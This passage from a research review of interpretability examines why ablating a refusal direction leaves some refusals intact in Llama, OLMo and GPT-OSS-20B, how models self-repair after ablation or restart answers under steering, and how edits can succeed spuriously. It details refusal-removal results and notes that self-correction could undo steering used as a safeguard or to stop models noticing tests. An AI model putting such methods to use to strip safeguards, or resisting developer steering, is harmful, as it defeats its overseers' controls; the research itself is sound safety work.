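To find out why, Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied activations from one to the other. Copying only the part associated with moral content reproduced 85% of the full effect on refusal in Llama, but 43% in OLMo at the same layer. Llama's refusals thus seem to draw on a broader moral assessment, and OLMo's mostly on a narrower signal of harm. A broader basis might make refusal harder to remove by ablating one direction. Reblitz-Richardson presents this as a hypothesis, because the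 models also differ in size, training and how they divide text into tokens.

Part of the difference may come from the intervention. Reblitz-Richardson edited a single layer of each model. Wang and colleagues ablated one direction across the middle third of the layers in the same Llama model, and found this was enough to suppress refusals of harmful requests. The two studies also used different prompts and directions, so the comparison is not exact, but it means the model's design alone cannot explain the refusals left in Llama.

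An experiment on OLMo shows that the effect depends on how the direction is removed. Reblitz-Richardson obtained the results above by changing the model's weights, the fixed numbers it learned in training. Removing the direction from the activations at one layer instead changed the model's response from refusal to compliance on 17 of 100 harmful requests, but from compliance to refusal on 33. The refusal rate rose from 62% to 78%. All the changed answers were coherent, and removing five random directions changed no decisions. The direction clearly affects refusal in OLMo, but removing it does not simply turn refusal off.

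GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers, was the most resistant. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt changed only 4% of refusals on new requests, and removing one from the last token of the reasoning changed none. Removing a third, averaged over the reasoning, eliminated 88% of refusals, but only by making the output incoherent. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that no single direction removes refusal in this model, though the result covers only the three directions tested. Written reasoning may give such a model a second route to refusal.

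Models also differ in how they build a refusal direction. In *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) found that a minority of components accounts for most of the direction's effect in four other models, but that two of the four also carry some of the signal elsewhere.

### Three explanations for the same residue

Suppose a model refuses 100 requests, and ablating one direction leaves 30 of those refusals in place. A second direction may produce them. If so, ablating both directions should remove the remaining 30 and leave the text coherent. Wollschläger and colleagues came closest to this test when they combined independent directions. Their results show that several directions can contribute to refusals of harmful requests, but not whether refusals for other reasons depend on the same directions.

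Alternatively, the 30 refusals may be a different behaviour that is also called refusal. If so, they should have something in common, such as a missing detail in the request or an instruction to decline. Joad et al. and Wang et al. both found this kind of pattern. Redefining the behaviour as "refusal of harmful requests" would remove many of these exceptions from the count without changing the model. The narrower claim may well be correct, but it supports only a narrower safety claim. Neither study can establish whether the other refusals have a separate mechanism or share one that the chosen direction only partly captures.

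The refusals that remain may also depend on the model's design. If so, the same intervention on the same requests should leave few refusals in one model and many in another, as Reblitz-Richardson found. But comparing a few model families cannot show which difference in design is responsible. To find out, researchers would need models that differ in only one respect, such as two versions of the same base model, only one of which was trained to reason before answering.

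These explanations can all be true at once, and none of the studies fully separates them. A more decisive experiment would give several models the same requests, sorted by the reason for refusing, and apply the same ablation at the same range of layers. It would also have to count only the requests that each model refused before ablation.

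## Can a model recover from an intervention while it is still applied?

Models sometimes recover, though usually only in part. When researchers ablate a component, later components can make up for some of the loss. A model under steering occasionally breaks off an off-topic answer and starts again. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, that text can preserve a decision even after steering has changed the activations. Each of these can produce exceptions even when the intervention targets the right component or direction.

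### Backup heads

The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. In the prompt, Mary and John go to a store, and the text stops just as John is giving someone a drink. The next word should be "Mary", and three attention heads do most of the copying of that name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the margin between the logits of the right and wrong names. Ablating the three heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads roughly tripled their combined contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the separate effects.

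Researchers can measure this kind of compensation because a model computes its logits from a running sum. They can work out how much each component adds to the logit of a given token, which they call the component's direct effect. If nothing else changed after an ablation, the logit would fall by exactly that amount. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the discrepancy:

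self-repair = change in the logit − change in the component's direct effect

Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5 on the logit, and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, so the rest of the model has made up for more than half of the lost direct effect.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found in *The Hydra Effect* that a language model can partly compensate for an ablated layer. They ablated whole layers of attention heads in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind while it completed 1,209 factual sentences. In some cases, a later attention layer took over part of the ablated layer's work. The late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lower the logit of the leading answer, but they lowered it less after the ablation. When middle layers were ablated, these two changes together reversed about 70% of the drop in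 that logit.

The model recovered even though Google DeepMind had trained it without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of a network during training so that the network learns to work without them. Dropout had been an earlier explanation for this kind of recovery. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training might occasionally break components by accident, which would have a similar effect, but they did not test this.

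Rushing and Nanda then ablated single heads in several model families, using ordinary text rather than one narrow task. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was incomplete and erratic. For the same head, the rest of the model restored almost none of the lost performance on some tokens and overcompensated on others, where ablation improved the prediction. Ablating the same component can therefore succeed on one input and fail on another.

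### Compensation that was there all along

Rushing and Nanda found that perhaps 30% of the self-repair comes from a rescaling step and doesn't require the model to detect the damage. Before a model computes its logits, it rescales the running sum to a standard size. Removing a component usually makes the sum smaller, so the rescaling enlarges whatever is left. For example, suppose the ablated component contributed 1 to a logit and everything else contributed 4. If the ablation shrinks the sum from length 10 to 9.5, the remaining contribution grows to 4 × 10/9.5, or about 4.2. This restores a fifth of the loss without any component changing what it does.

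Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that most of the rest is also automatic. They asked four models whether statements were true or false and paired each statement with one that had the opposite answer. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They varied these neurons' activations with a setting λ, where 1 is the normal value, −1 is the value from the paired statement, and 0 is halfway between. They then measured how much each of 81 later components supported the correct verdict. For 68 of them, a straight line described the support well:

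E(λ) = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative γ a counterweight, and 52 of the 68 components were counterweights. Suppose one has own = −0.5 and γ = −1.5. In the untouched model its support is −2, so it works against the correct verdict. Its support rises to −0.5 at λ = 0 and to +1 at λ = −1. Someone who saw only the −2 and the +1 might think a backup had switched on to restore the correct verdict, but the component followed the same rule throughout.

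The same analysis shows that ablation is stronger on some inputs than on others. If a neuron's activation is 3 for one statement and −3 for its partner, setting it to zero puts it halfway between them, at λ = 0. If the two values are 3 and 1, zero lies beyond the partner's value, at λ = −2. Directional ablation also sets a coordinate to zero, so its strength probably varies in the same way. Some exceptions may be inputs where the intervention was weaker or stronger than the researcher intended.

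Ahmad and colleagues studied one task with one-word answers, and their law held only for λ between −1 and 1. But they also tested the law on the GPT-2 name task, where seven of the ten heads they could test followed it. All seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues call the backups in this task dormant, but by their own figures these heads contributed 0.57 to the margin before any ablation.

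Layers also compensate for each other without any intervention. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the updates that neighbouring layers add to the running sum. In five of seven model families, a layer's update tended to point partly against the one before it, with typical cosine similarities of −0.15 to −0.3. Doubling one layer's update made the next layer oppose it more strongly, while removing it sometimes made the next layer push in the removed update's direction instead, especially early in the model.

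This could weaken steering too. If a researcher adds αr and the next layer responds by adding eαr, the total is (1 + e)αr, which is half the original push if e = −0.5 and nothing if e = −1. Patrawala and colleagues found that where neighbouring layers opposed each other, e clustered around −1 and 0.5 for the main directions in a layer's update, so the next layer cancelled some directions almost completely and strengthened others. They suggest that this may be why steering can need very large multiples of a direction, but they did not test it on steering vectors.

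### What a small effect of ablation means

If ablating a component changes little, the component may be unimportant, or the rest of the model may have compensated for its loss. A single ablation can't distinguish these two cases. Each of the two alarm sensors from earlier would look unimportant if only that one were removed.

Gong and colleagues proved that this can defeat any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model. A perfectly dormant backup and an irrelevant component can have the same activations, the same influence on the output and the same effect when ablated. They differ only after the main component is gone. Gong and colleagues therefore rank each candidate u by how much its effect grows once a chosen set S is missing:

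growth = (effect of ablating u after S) − (effect of ablating u alone)

The second sensor's effect grows from none of the alarm to all of it, while a component unrelated to the alarm shows zero growth.

In GPT-2 small, this score ranked a known backup head above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Gong and colleagues also ablated the three main heads while holding the eight top-ranked heads at their normal outputs to stop those eight from compensating. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, which confirms that the eight heads had been sustaining the behaviour.

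The method is better at finding candidate backups than at proving that none remain. The researcher has to know which components to remove first, and a backup may have backups of its own. In tests on twelve sets of heads in four types of mechanism, the method's score agreed with a direct measurement of repair in eleven cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Starting the answer again

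McKenzie and colleagues studied recovery that is visible in the text, as when Llama-3.3-70B broke off its answer about body positions and returned to probability. They gave five models 38 requests to explain topics from mathematics to housekeeping. They steered the models towards unrelated concepts throughout each answer, using vectors from sparse autoencoder features. Another language model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, split each answer into attempts wherever the steered model explicitly started over, and scored each attempt. The researchers adjusted the steering strength for each feature until first attempts scored about 30 out of 100 on average.

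Llama-3.3-70B started over in 7.4% of 4,877 steered answers. In 3.8% of all the steered answers, the last attempt was better than the first, and McKenzie and colleagues count these as successful "endogenous steering resistance". This success rate was below 1% in Llama-3.1-8B and in three Gemma 2 models (2B, 9B and 27B). Without steering, none of the models started over in 7,892 trials. The behaviour does not depend on sparse autoencoders, because steering Llama-3.3-70B with vectors derived from Wikipedia article titles gave a similar success rate of 3.6%.

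Recovery was often incomplete. The second attempt at explaining probability scored 75, up from 0, but it included an apparently irrelevant law of optics. Restarts were most common slightly below the calibrated strength, and stronger steering tended to produce repetitive text instead.

The 3.8% does not estimate how often steering fails in normal use, because McKenzie and colleagues chose a strength that left room for recovery and chose the layer partly because recoveries there were easier to interpret. They also counted only explicit restarts. When they tried to measure silent recoveries, their automatic judge scored many answers much higher than a human rater did, so nobody knows how common silent recoveries are.

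### Does the model detect the steering?

A model that restarts its answer may have detected something wrong in its activations, or it may just be reacting to the off-topic words it has already written. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues had the same model continue the beginnings of steered answers without steering. It restarted in 7% to 13.5% of cases, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. With steering on, the model restarted on comparable prompts only 2% to 3% of the time, and about half of those restarts succeeded. The text alone is therefore enough to trigger a restart, and steering makes restarts rarer and less effective.

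A second experiment examined why the model stays on topic afterwards. For 447 recoveries, McKenzie and colleagues compared the relevance of three kinds of text, all produced under steering:

- with no on-topic text to build on, the answer scored 8.7
- after an on-topic passage written without steering, the continuation scored 30.4
- the text that naturally followed a restart scored 54.5

Recent on-topic text helps, but it explains only about half of the improvement. The rest might come from the wording of the correction, since "that's not right" could guide what follows better than an ordinary on-topic passage, or from internal computation that counteracts the steering. The experiment does not separate these possibilities.

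There is some evidence that the model's internal features contribute to recovery. McKenzie and colleagues found 26 features that responded differently to matching and mismatched pairs of prompts and answers. Ablating all 26 lowered the recovery rate from 3.8% to 2.8%, while ablating random features of similar activity left it about the same, at 4.2%. The ablation also reduced recovery by 30% to 45% on 20 new prompts. But about half of the features were more active on on-topic text, and ablating either half reduced recovery, which one would not expect from a simple detector of off-topic text. Most recoveries also still occurred with all 26 features ablated.

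Changing the prompt had a much larger effect. When McKenzie and colleagues told Llama-3.3-70B to stop and return to the topic if it noticed itself drifting, the recovery rate rose from 3.8% to 14.8%. The model tried to correct itself more often, but each attempt was about as likely to succeed as before. Training Llama-3.1-8B on examples of self-correction had a similar result. The success rate of steering therefore depends on the instructions as well as the vector, and an ordinary-looking change to a system prompt could lower it.

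This kind of recovery could protect a model from someone who tampers with its activations, but it could also undo steering that developers use as a safeguard. McKenzie and colleagues steered only towards irrelevant topics, so it is still unknown whether models recover in the same way from steering that concerns honesty or harm.

### When the reasoning carries the decision

When a reasoning model writes its answer, its input includes the reasoning it has already written. Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tested how much this text contributes to refusals in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They steered the model away from refusing 100 harmful requests that it normally refuses.

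When the researchers kept the reasoning from the original, unsteered run, steering reversed at most 39% to 43% of the refusals, depending on the direction. When they removed that reasoning, steering reversed up to 70%, so the reasoning had evidently helped to preserve the refusals. The figure rose to 94% when the model wrote new reasoning under steering. When they kept this new reasoning but turned the steering off, 48% of the refusals were still reversed. Both the written text and the activations can therefore change the decision, but neither fully controls it.

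Yang and colleagues describe the reasoning as actively counteracting the steering, but the experiment supports a more limited reading. The reasoning that preserved refusals came from a run without steering, so the steering could not affect it. When steering was applied from the start, the reasoning changed too, and very few refusals survived. Written reasoning therefore looks more like a second route to the decision, which an intervention may or may not affect, than a way to recover from steering. This may help explain why ablating single directions had so little effect on refusals in GPT-OSS-20B.

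The results come from one small model. Removing the reasoning also puts a reasoning model in an unusual situation, which could itself weaken its refusals. Yang and colleagues did not test which parts of the reasoning mattered. But their results show that a success rate for a reasoning model means little unless the tester reports whether the steering was on while the model reasoned.

### Do larger models resist more?

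A forum post, *Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, argues that steering with a single vector will fail as models improve. Such steering works only within a range of strengths. If it is too weak, the model recovers, and if it is too strong, the output becomes incoherent. If better models could recover from stronger steering but still became incoherent at the same strength, this range would shrink and eventually disappear. The post is mainly a warning to people who rely on steering to stop models from noticing tests.

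The post's evidence is a small experiment with Google's Gemma 3 models. The question was what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon), and the steering vector was the difference between the activations for "owl" and "hawk" in one sentence. The post compares the steering strength at which models began to answer "owl" with the strength at which they failed five simple programming questions. The gap between these two strengths was smaller in larger models, and the largest became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer. Two further questions, tried on the three smaller models, showed the same trend.

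Commenters objected that this was the simplest possible form of steering, and that better methods might remain effective as models grow. One reported that a different method showed no clear decline across Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. The post's author agreed that better methods needed testing, but replied that safety would then depend on continuing to invent them. The author also suspected that larger models might store facts more redundantly, which would make false facts especially hard to induce without making steering harder in general.

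The experiment is too small to establish that larger models recover more often. Only the largest model recovered often, but it also differed from the others in training and architecture, and the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model hardly recovered at all. McKenzie and colleagues cite some support for a trend with size from a 2025 study by Ali and colleagues, which found that steering with contrasting prompts became less effective as models grew.

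Compensation for ablation shows the opposite trend in the best comparison so far. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) tested six Pythia models, all trained on the same data in the same order. The task was again to complete a sentence with the right name. To compare the models fairly, the paper estimated the effect of ablating heads that together contributed 0.5 to the margin. In the model with 410 million parameters, the rest of the network restored about 0.55, slightly more than the loss. In the model with 12 billion, 0.38 of the loss remained.

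Much of the difference came from heads that normally lower the logit of the correct name. These heads reduced the margin by about 1.1 in the smallest model but only 0.2 in the largest, so the largest had less suppression to release after the ablation. The largest model still had backup heads. When Gupta and colleagues held these at their normal outputs, the damage increased by about 0.30, even though the attention heads' net response had restored only 0.07. Opposing changes in different heads may partly cancel out, but they have not tested this.

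These findings do not contradict each other, because they concern different interventions and tasks. But they mean that a success rate measured on one model may not carry over to another, and that a larger model is not necessarily more resistant. A researcher who tested an ablation only on the smallest Pythia model would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered, which is false for the largest. Steering tests on Llama-3.1-8B alone would have shown almost no restarts, so a researcher might not have looked for them in the 70-billion-parameter model.

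## What do the exceptions show about whether the mechanism is understood?

An exception may mean that researchers are wrong about how the model produces a behaviour, or only that they tested their explanation with a poor edit, as in the earlier two-coordinate example. At least six causes can produce the same exception, and each needs a different test.

### When the measurement or the tool is at fault

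Grading errors are the easiest cause of exceptions to rule out, and they aren't evidence against the explanation or the tool. To check for them, someone who does not know which outputs came from the edited model should relabel the exceptions and a random sample of the successes. Relabeling only the exceptions could raise the success rate but never lower it.

The researcher may also have estimated the direction badly, from prompts that were too few, too narrow, or different in some irrelevant respect such as length. The researcher can test this by recomputing the direction from other prompts, including some that resemble the exceptions. If the new direction works on exceptions held back from the calculation, and still works on the old successes, the original estimate was probably bad. The test uses held-back exceptions because a direction fitted to particular inputs may work on them for reasons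 unrelated to the mechanism.

If an intervention failed because it was too weak or too strong, adjusting its strength on the same case should make it succeed. Such an exception counts only against the tool, not against the explanation of the mechanism. But testing two strengths may not be enough, because the effect does not always grow steadily with strength. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) studied models that store facts and look them up later, and amplified the features involved. In a model with 4 billion parameters, amplifying them fivefold cut the share of facts recalled to 22%, but amplifying them tenfold brought it back to 87%. Someone who had tried only the fivefold setting might have concluded that these features hinder recall.

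Braun attributes the unreliability in the multiple-choice tests described earlier mainly to variation in the direction of the individual activation differences, because their lengths clustered around a single value in every dataset. This clustering makes the required steering strength predictable, so strength was probably not the main problem.

Billa tried to diagnose failures using measurements on each prompt, and sorted the failed prompts into four types. In the most common type, which made up 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model family, the activation started on the negative side of the steering direction. Billa concludes that the tool did not cause these failures, because the model did not encode the concept for those prompts. But a negative starting point could also mean that the push was too weak, or that the direction was wrong for that prompt. Testing a stronger push and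 a recomputed direction would help distinguish these explanations. In another 10% to 27% of failures, the output was highly sensitive to small changes in the activation.

### When the explanation is at fault

The model may not represent the concept as a single direction. Suppose a behaviour occurs whenever an activation (x, y) lies outside a circle of radius 2 centred on the origin. Adding 3 to x moves (0, 0) to (3, 0) and triggers the behaviour, but it moves (−3, 0) to (0, 0) and stops it. A push of length 3 in any direction will move some activations into the circle. To test for a curved representation, researchers can compute a separate direction for each region of activation space, as *Curveball Steering* did, and check whether each works best in its own region. If the representation is flat but has several dimensions, ablating several directions together should remove the exceptions.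 Either result would count against the claim that one direction represents the behaviour, although the researchers may still have found the right part of the model.

If a second mechanism produces the exceptions, ablating a direction computed from them alone should stop the behaviour on new inputs of the same kind but change little elsewhere. Ablating the original direction should change little on those inputs but stop the behaviour on the others. If one improved direction controls the behaviour in both groups, there was probably only one mechanism, and the original direction captured part of it. A second mechanism would refute the claim that the first accounts for the whole behaviour, but the account of the first may still be correct.

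Researchers can test for compensation by holding later components at their normal outputs during the ablation, as Gong and colleagues did, and checking whether the exception disappears. Compensation is compatible with the claim that the ablated component normally produces the behaviour, but it refutes the claim that the behaviour cannot occur without that component.

Removing an exception does not always identify its cause. If stronger steering removes it, for example, the original steering may have been too weak, or the model may have been compensating for it. Researchers therefore need to run the other tests even after one of them has removed the exception.

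### Thirty exceptions in a thousand

Suppose a researcher ablates a direction to stop a model from asking clarifying questions. An automatic grader counts 30 exceptions among 1,000 inputs, a success rate of 97%. The researcher relabels the exceptions by hand and finds that 10 were successes, which raises the rate to 98%. The researcher then checks 100 of the 970 inputs that the grader marked as successes and finds no failures. If 2 of the 100 had been failures, about 19 of the 970 probably would have been too, and the true rate would have been nearer 96%.

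Of the 20 remaining exceptions, 15 are about medicine, which makes up only 5% of the test set. If topic were irrelevant, the expected number would be 20 × 0.05 = 1. The probability of getting 15 or more by chance is less than one in a quadrillion. Splitting the results by topic gives:

| Topic | Inputs | Exceptions | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Everything else | 950 | 5 | 0.5% |

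The overall failure rate of 2% describes neither group.

The cluster suggests that an explanation treating all requests alike is incomplete, because something about medical requests, or something that goes with them, changes what the ablation does. The problem might still lie in the tool, for instance if the prompts used to compute the direction included no medical ones. The researcher should therefore recompute the direction with medical prompts and test it on new medical requests. If the exceptions persist, a second mechanism becomes more likely. Perhaps the model has a separate reason for asking about a patient's age, such as that the right answer depends on it.

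The five scattered exceptions are weaker evidence of missing structure. A few failures could occur on any topic if the model was nearly undecided between asking and answering, or if it chooses words partly at random. Running those inputs several times would show how much chance contributes. But although the exceptions span different topics, they may share another property, such as length or format. In the tests by Tan and colleagues, for example, the answer's letter helped to explain failures.

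A researcher who checks many properties risks finding clusters that arose by chance. If a topic makes up 5% of the test set, the chance that at least four of the 20 exceptions fall in it is only 1.6%. But if the researcher checks 20 such topics, the chance of finding at least one cluster that large is between a quarter and a third. A researcher who suspects a smaller cluster should test that topic again on fresh inputs.

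### Success through a dormant pathway

The reverse problem is an intervention that succeeds even though the researcher has misidentified the mechanism. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen when researchers copy the part of an activation along one direction v from input A to input B:

h_B' = h_B + (h_A·v − h_B·v)v

If the model then answers B as though B had A's relevant property, it seems natural to conclude that v carries that property.

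Their example is a tiny network that copies its input x to its output. It computes three numbers, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second number plus the third. The first number is disconnected, because it never affects the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, because it is always zero. The third carries x.

Suppose the input is 1 and a researcher copies values from a run where it was 5. Copying the third number changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. Copying along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also changes the output to 5, even though it doesn't change the third number. It turns (1, 0, 1) into (3, 2, 1), and 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The disconnected first number differs between the two runs, so it determines how far the copy moves the dormant second number, which then changes the output.

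Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small, on the task of completing a sentence with the right name. They used an optimiser to find a direction in an MLP layer that earlier research had judged unimportant for the task. Copying along this direction reduced the margin between the right and wrong names by 47% on average, although copying the layer's entire activation increased the margin by 8%. They then removed the disconnected part of the direction, and the effect fell from 47% to 13.5%. For a direction in the running sum that they considered genuine, the same step lowered the effect only from 141% to 128%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

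In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They regard the result as a discovery about the network's structure, because the network does respond to the edit in this way. They also point out that the direction in GPT-2 changed the model's answer in at most 4.2% of cases, which they interpret as a failure to find anything relevant. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the average margin is the better measure, because several components that each shift it by half could together change the answer.

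Wu and colleagues also applied the removal test to the tiny network's third number, which does carry the information. Copying along the remainder of its direction raised the output from 1 to only 1.8, so it would wrongly fail the test. Rescaling the remainder to length one restores the full effect, but it does the same for the spurious direction, so the test cannot distinguish the two in this network. Both sides largely agree about what such an edit does, but a safety claim depends more on whether the unedited model uses the pathway, which a successful edit does not show.

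### Parasite features

A spurious edit can also work through a direction that the model normally uses. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe an edit that links two unrelated directions. One direction, d, separates inputs by some property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is a man or a woman. The other, s, controls some output, such as whether the next verb is singular or plural. When d and s are at right angles, the edit is

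h' = h_base + [d·(h_source − h_base)](d + λs)

The edit replaces a value in the base input with the corresponding value from the source input. The bracketed term measures how far the two inputs differ in gender, and λs converts that difference into an effect on the verb.

Sutter and colleagues proved that such an edit exists under three assumptions:

1. The output depends on the component along s, with one result above a threshold T and the other below −T.
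2. The inputs form two groups along d, one above D and the other below −D.
3. The groups are compact enough that gap/spread > (max + T)/(2D). Here "gap" is the smallest distance along s between any input and a threshold, "spread" is the largest difference along d within a group, and "max" is the largest component along s, ignoring its sign. The directions d and s must also not be parallel.

For example, suppose the groups lie at about −2 and 2 along d and vary by at most 0.2 within each group. Every input has a component of −2 or 2 along s, and T is 1. The left side of the inequality is then 1/0.2 = 5, and the right side is about 3/4. With λ = 1 and a base input at −2 along both directions, a source from the other group adds about 4 along s, which moves the base to about 2 and reverses the output. A source from the same group adds at most 0.2, so the output stays the same.

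The theorem concerns causal abstraction, a framework in which researchers test whether a network is equivalent to a simpler algorithm by making matching changes to both. Under the three assumptions, some linear edit makes the network match, on every pair of inputs, an algorithm that links the two directions. (The network and the algorithm must also agree before any edit, because copying a value from an input to itself changes nothing.) The network can therefore pass the test without exception even if it never uses the link.

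Sutter and colleagues trained edits of this kind in two language models. In Pythia-1B, they made the gender of the subject control whether the model continued "The woman next to the counter" with a singular or plural verb. English has no such rule, so a competent model does not need one.

The other experiment tested a mechanism that researchers had seriously proposed. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might compute a "carry the one" signal and use it to raise the tens digit. If so, replacing that signal with one from 18 + 11, which has no carry, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Sutter and colleagues found an edit that produced changes like this. But they could also train the carry signal to change answers by any amount from 1 to 9, with at least 96.6% accuracy. A carry in ordinary addition never changes the answer by 3, so the original edit's success is weak evidence that the model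 uses this signal to carry.

Sutter and colleagues then ablated the two dimensions that the edit used. Accuracy on the additions fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. When they ablated random pairs of dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12%. The edit was enough to change the answer, but the model hardly needed those dimensions to add. Compensation could have hidden some of the damage, as they acknowledge. The position of the inputs provides separate evidence. For a genuine feature, the direction that separates the inputs roughly lines up with the direction that controls the output. In both of these cases, the two directions were at right angles.

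### Activations that no prompt can produce

Steering may also put a model in a state it never reaches on its own. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, argue that almost surely no prompt produces the same activations as steering. A model has a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so it accepts only a finite number of prompts. Each prompt gives one activation at a particular layer and token, so the reachable activations are isolated points in a continuous space. A prompt could match a steered activation only if adding the steering vector to one of these points landed exactly on another.

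Researchers compute the steering vector from the same model, so the proof has to rule out a systematic match between the steered activation and one produced by a prompt. Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between a steered activation and the activation from some other prompt, as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic (smooth in a strong sense), so it is zero either for all weights or only on a set of weights with probability zero. They construct weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first case. The result covers difference-of-means vectors computed from at least two prompts on each side. Even if someone chooses a vector that forces a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next.

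They also searched for matching prompts in three models with about 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. The search tried every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations but failed at the first token for every steered one. When they took the nearest token at each position instead, they usually recovered the original prompt.

The theorem is only about exact equality. Adding a millionth to one number in an activation could make it unreachable by any prompt without noticeably changing the answer. Mishra and colleagues leave for future work the question of how close prompts can come to a steered activation. The theorem also does not rule out a prompt that produces the same behaviour through different activations. But it does show that a successful steering test is not, by itself, evidence that the model would enter the same internal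 state in normal use.

In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine the more practical question of when unnatural activations matter. Such activations are easy to create. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, and a researcher combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r). The result, (r, r), lies outside the disc because it is √2 times as far from the origin as either original. Grant and colleagues found that three common kinds of intervention, including edits along a difference of means, moved activations away from their natural distribution.

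On one account, a change to a model's activations is harmless if later layers ignore it and harmful if it activates a normally dormant pathway. The same change may be harmless for a claim about the final output but harmful for a claim about how one layer computes it. If exceptions occur mainly where the edited activations lie far from natural ones, the edit itself may be causing the unexpected behaviour, and the exceptions are weak evidence about the intact model.

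### Do exceptions refute an explanation?

If an exception remains when the grading is correct and the tool is sound, one view is that it refutes any claim to have fully explained the behaviour. The strict definitions of causal abstraction support this view by requiring the network and the algorithm to match on every pair of inputs. Wu and colleagues note that complete agreement is uncommon in practice, and treat a higher rate of agreement as a reason for more confidence. Parasite features show that even complete agreement does not establish that the mechanism is understood, since a spurious edit can achieve it.

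Another view is that exceptions only limit the scope of an explanation. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) applies this view to measures that predict steering success within a single setting. If such a measure fails in another setting, the paper describes it as not transferring rather than as refuted, because its inventors never claimed it would work there.

Narrowing an explanation's scope is reasonable when researchers state the scope before the test. In the earlier example, the researcher could limit the explanation to requests that are not about medicine. Anyone can recognise such requests without running the intervention, and a new test could check whether the failure rate stays near 0.5%. But if the researcher waits until after each test and then excludes whatever failed, no result could count against the explanation.

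A third view is that researchers should judge an explanation by how well it predicts what happens on new inputs, not by whether it amounts to "full understanding". Sutter and colleagues come close to this view when they call for more attention to robustness and generalisability. By this standard, a researcher who predicts that an ablation will fail on medical requests, and correctly explains why, understands more than one whose ablation has fewer exceptions but who cannot predict any of them.

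Prediction is the most useful of these standards for judging an explanation, but it has to cover new interventions as well as new inputs. The edits in *Parasite Features* also worked on inputs that Sutter and colleagues had kept out of training. A different intervention, ablation, exposed the problem with the carry signal. If the model relied on those dimensions to add, ablating them should have damaged its arithmetic, but it didn't.

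### Averages and agreement everywhere

These disagreements are partly about what "faithful" means. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) studied explanations that identify which input features mattered to a model's decision. They argue that asking for an accurate explanation leaves several choices open: what the explanation claims, which comparisons should test it, how to combine the results, and how strictly the claim must hold.

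A constructed example with one model, one input and three explanations shows how much the choice of criterion matters, because each of three criteria ranked a different explanation first. The first criterion tests whether the explanation predicts how the model's score changes when each feature changes. The second keeps only the features the explanation ranks as most important and tests whether the score stays high, which resembles a test of sufficiency. The third removes those features and tests whether the score falls, which resembles a test of necessity.

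Shanklin and colleagues analysed eight criteria in all. Seven use an average and one uses a correlation, so none requires the explanation to hold in every comparison. Steering and ablation involve the same choice. Let a_i be 1 if an intervention works on input i and 0 if it does not. A claim about the average and a claim about every input are then

(a₁ + … + a_n)/n ≥ 0.95 and min(a₁, …, a_n) = 1

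With 20 exceptions in 1,000 inputs, the average success score is 0.98 and the minimum is 0. These data support the claim about the average but contradict the claim about every input. A third claim, that the success rate is at least 95% within every topic, would also be false because the rate for medicine is 70%.

In *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026), a set of stress tests for steering methods, one configuration retained much of its performance on average but failed the benchmark because its worst retention score was 0.653. Under stress, the activations still moved in the intended direction, and did so more consistently between inputs than without stress, so the failure is not explained by a push in the wrong direction. A researcher who reported only the average, or only the movement of the activations, would have missed the failure.

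## How are the inputs that an explanation gets wrong found?

Researchers find these inputs by testing inputs at random, by ranking a large sample and reading the worst cases, or by altering inputs until the explanation fails. Such searches have shown that circuits with good average scores can miss most of a model's mistakes, and that a steered model can pass ordinary safety tests but fail adversarial ones. A search that finds no failures is harder to interpret, because it may have been too weak to find them.

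### Ranking a million cases

Early work mostly judged circuits by how well they matched the full model on average. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst failures of three published circuits. The first, in GPT-2 small, completes a sentence with the right name, the task described earlier. The second, in the same model, completes phrases such as "from the year 1694 to 16" with a later year. The third, in a four-layer model, predicts the next parameter in a Python function's documentation.

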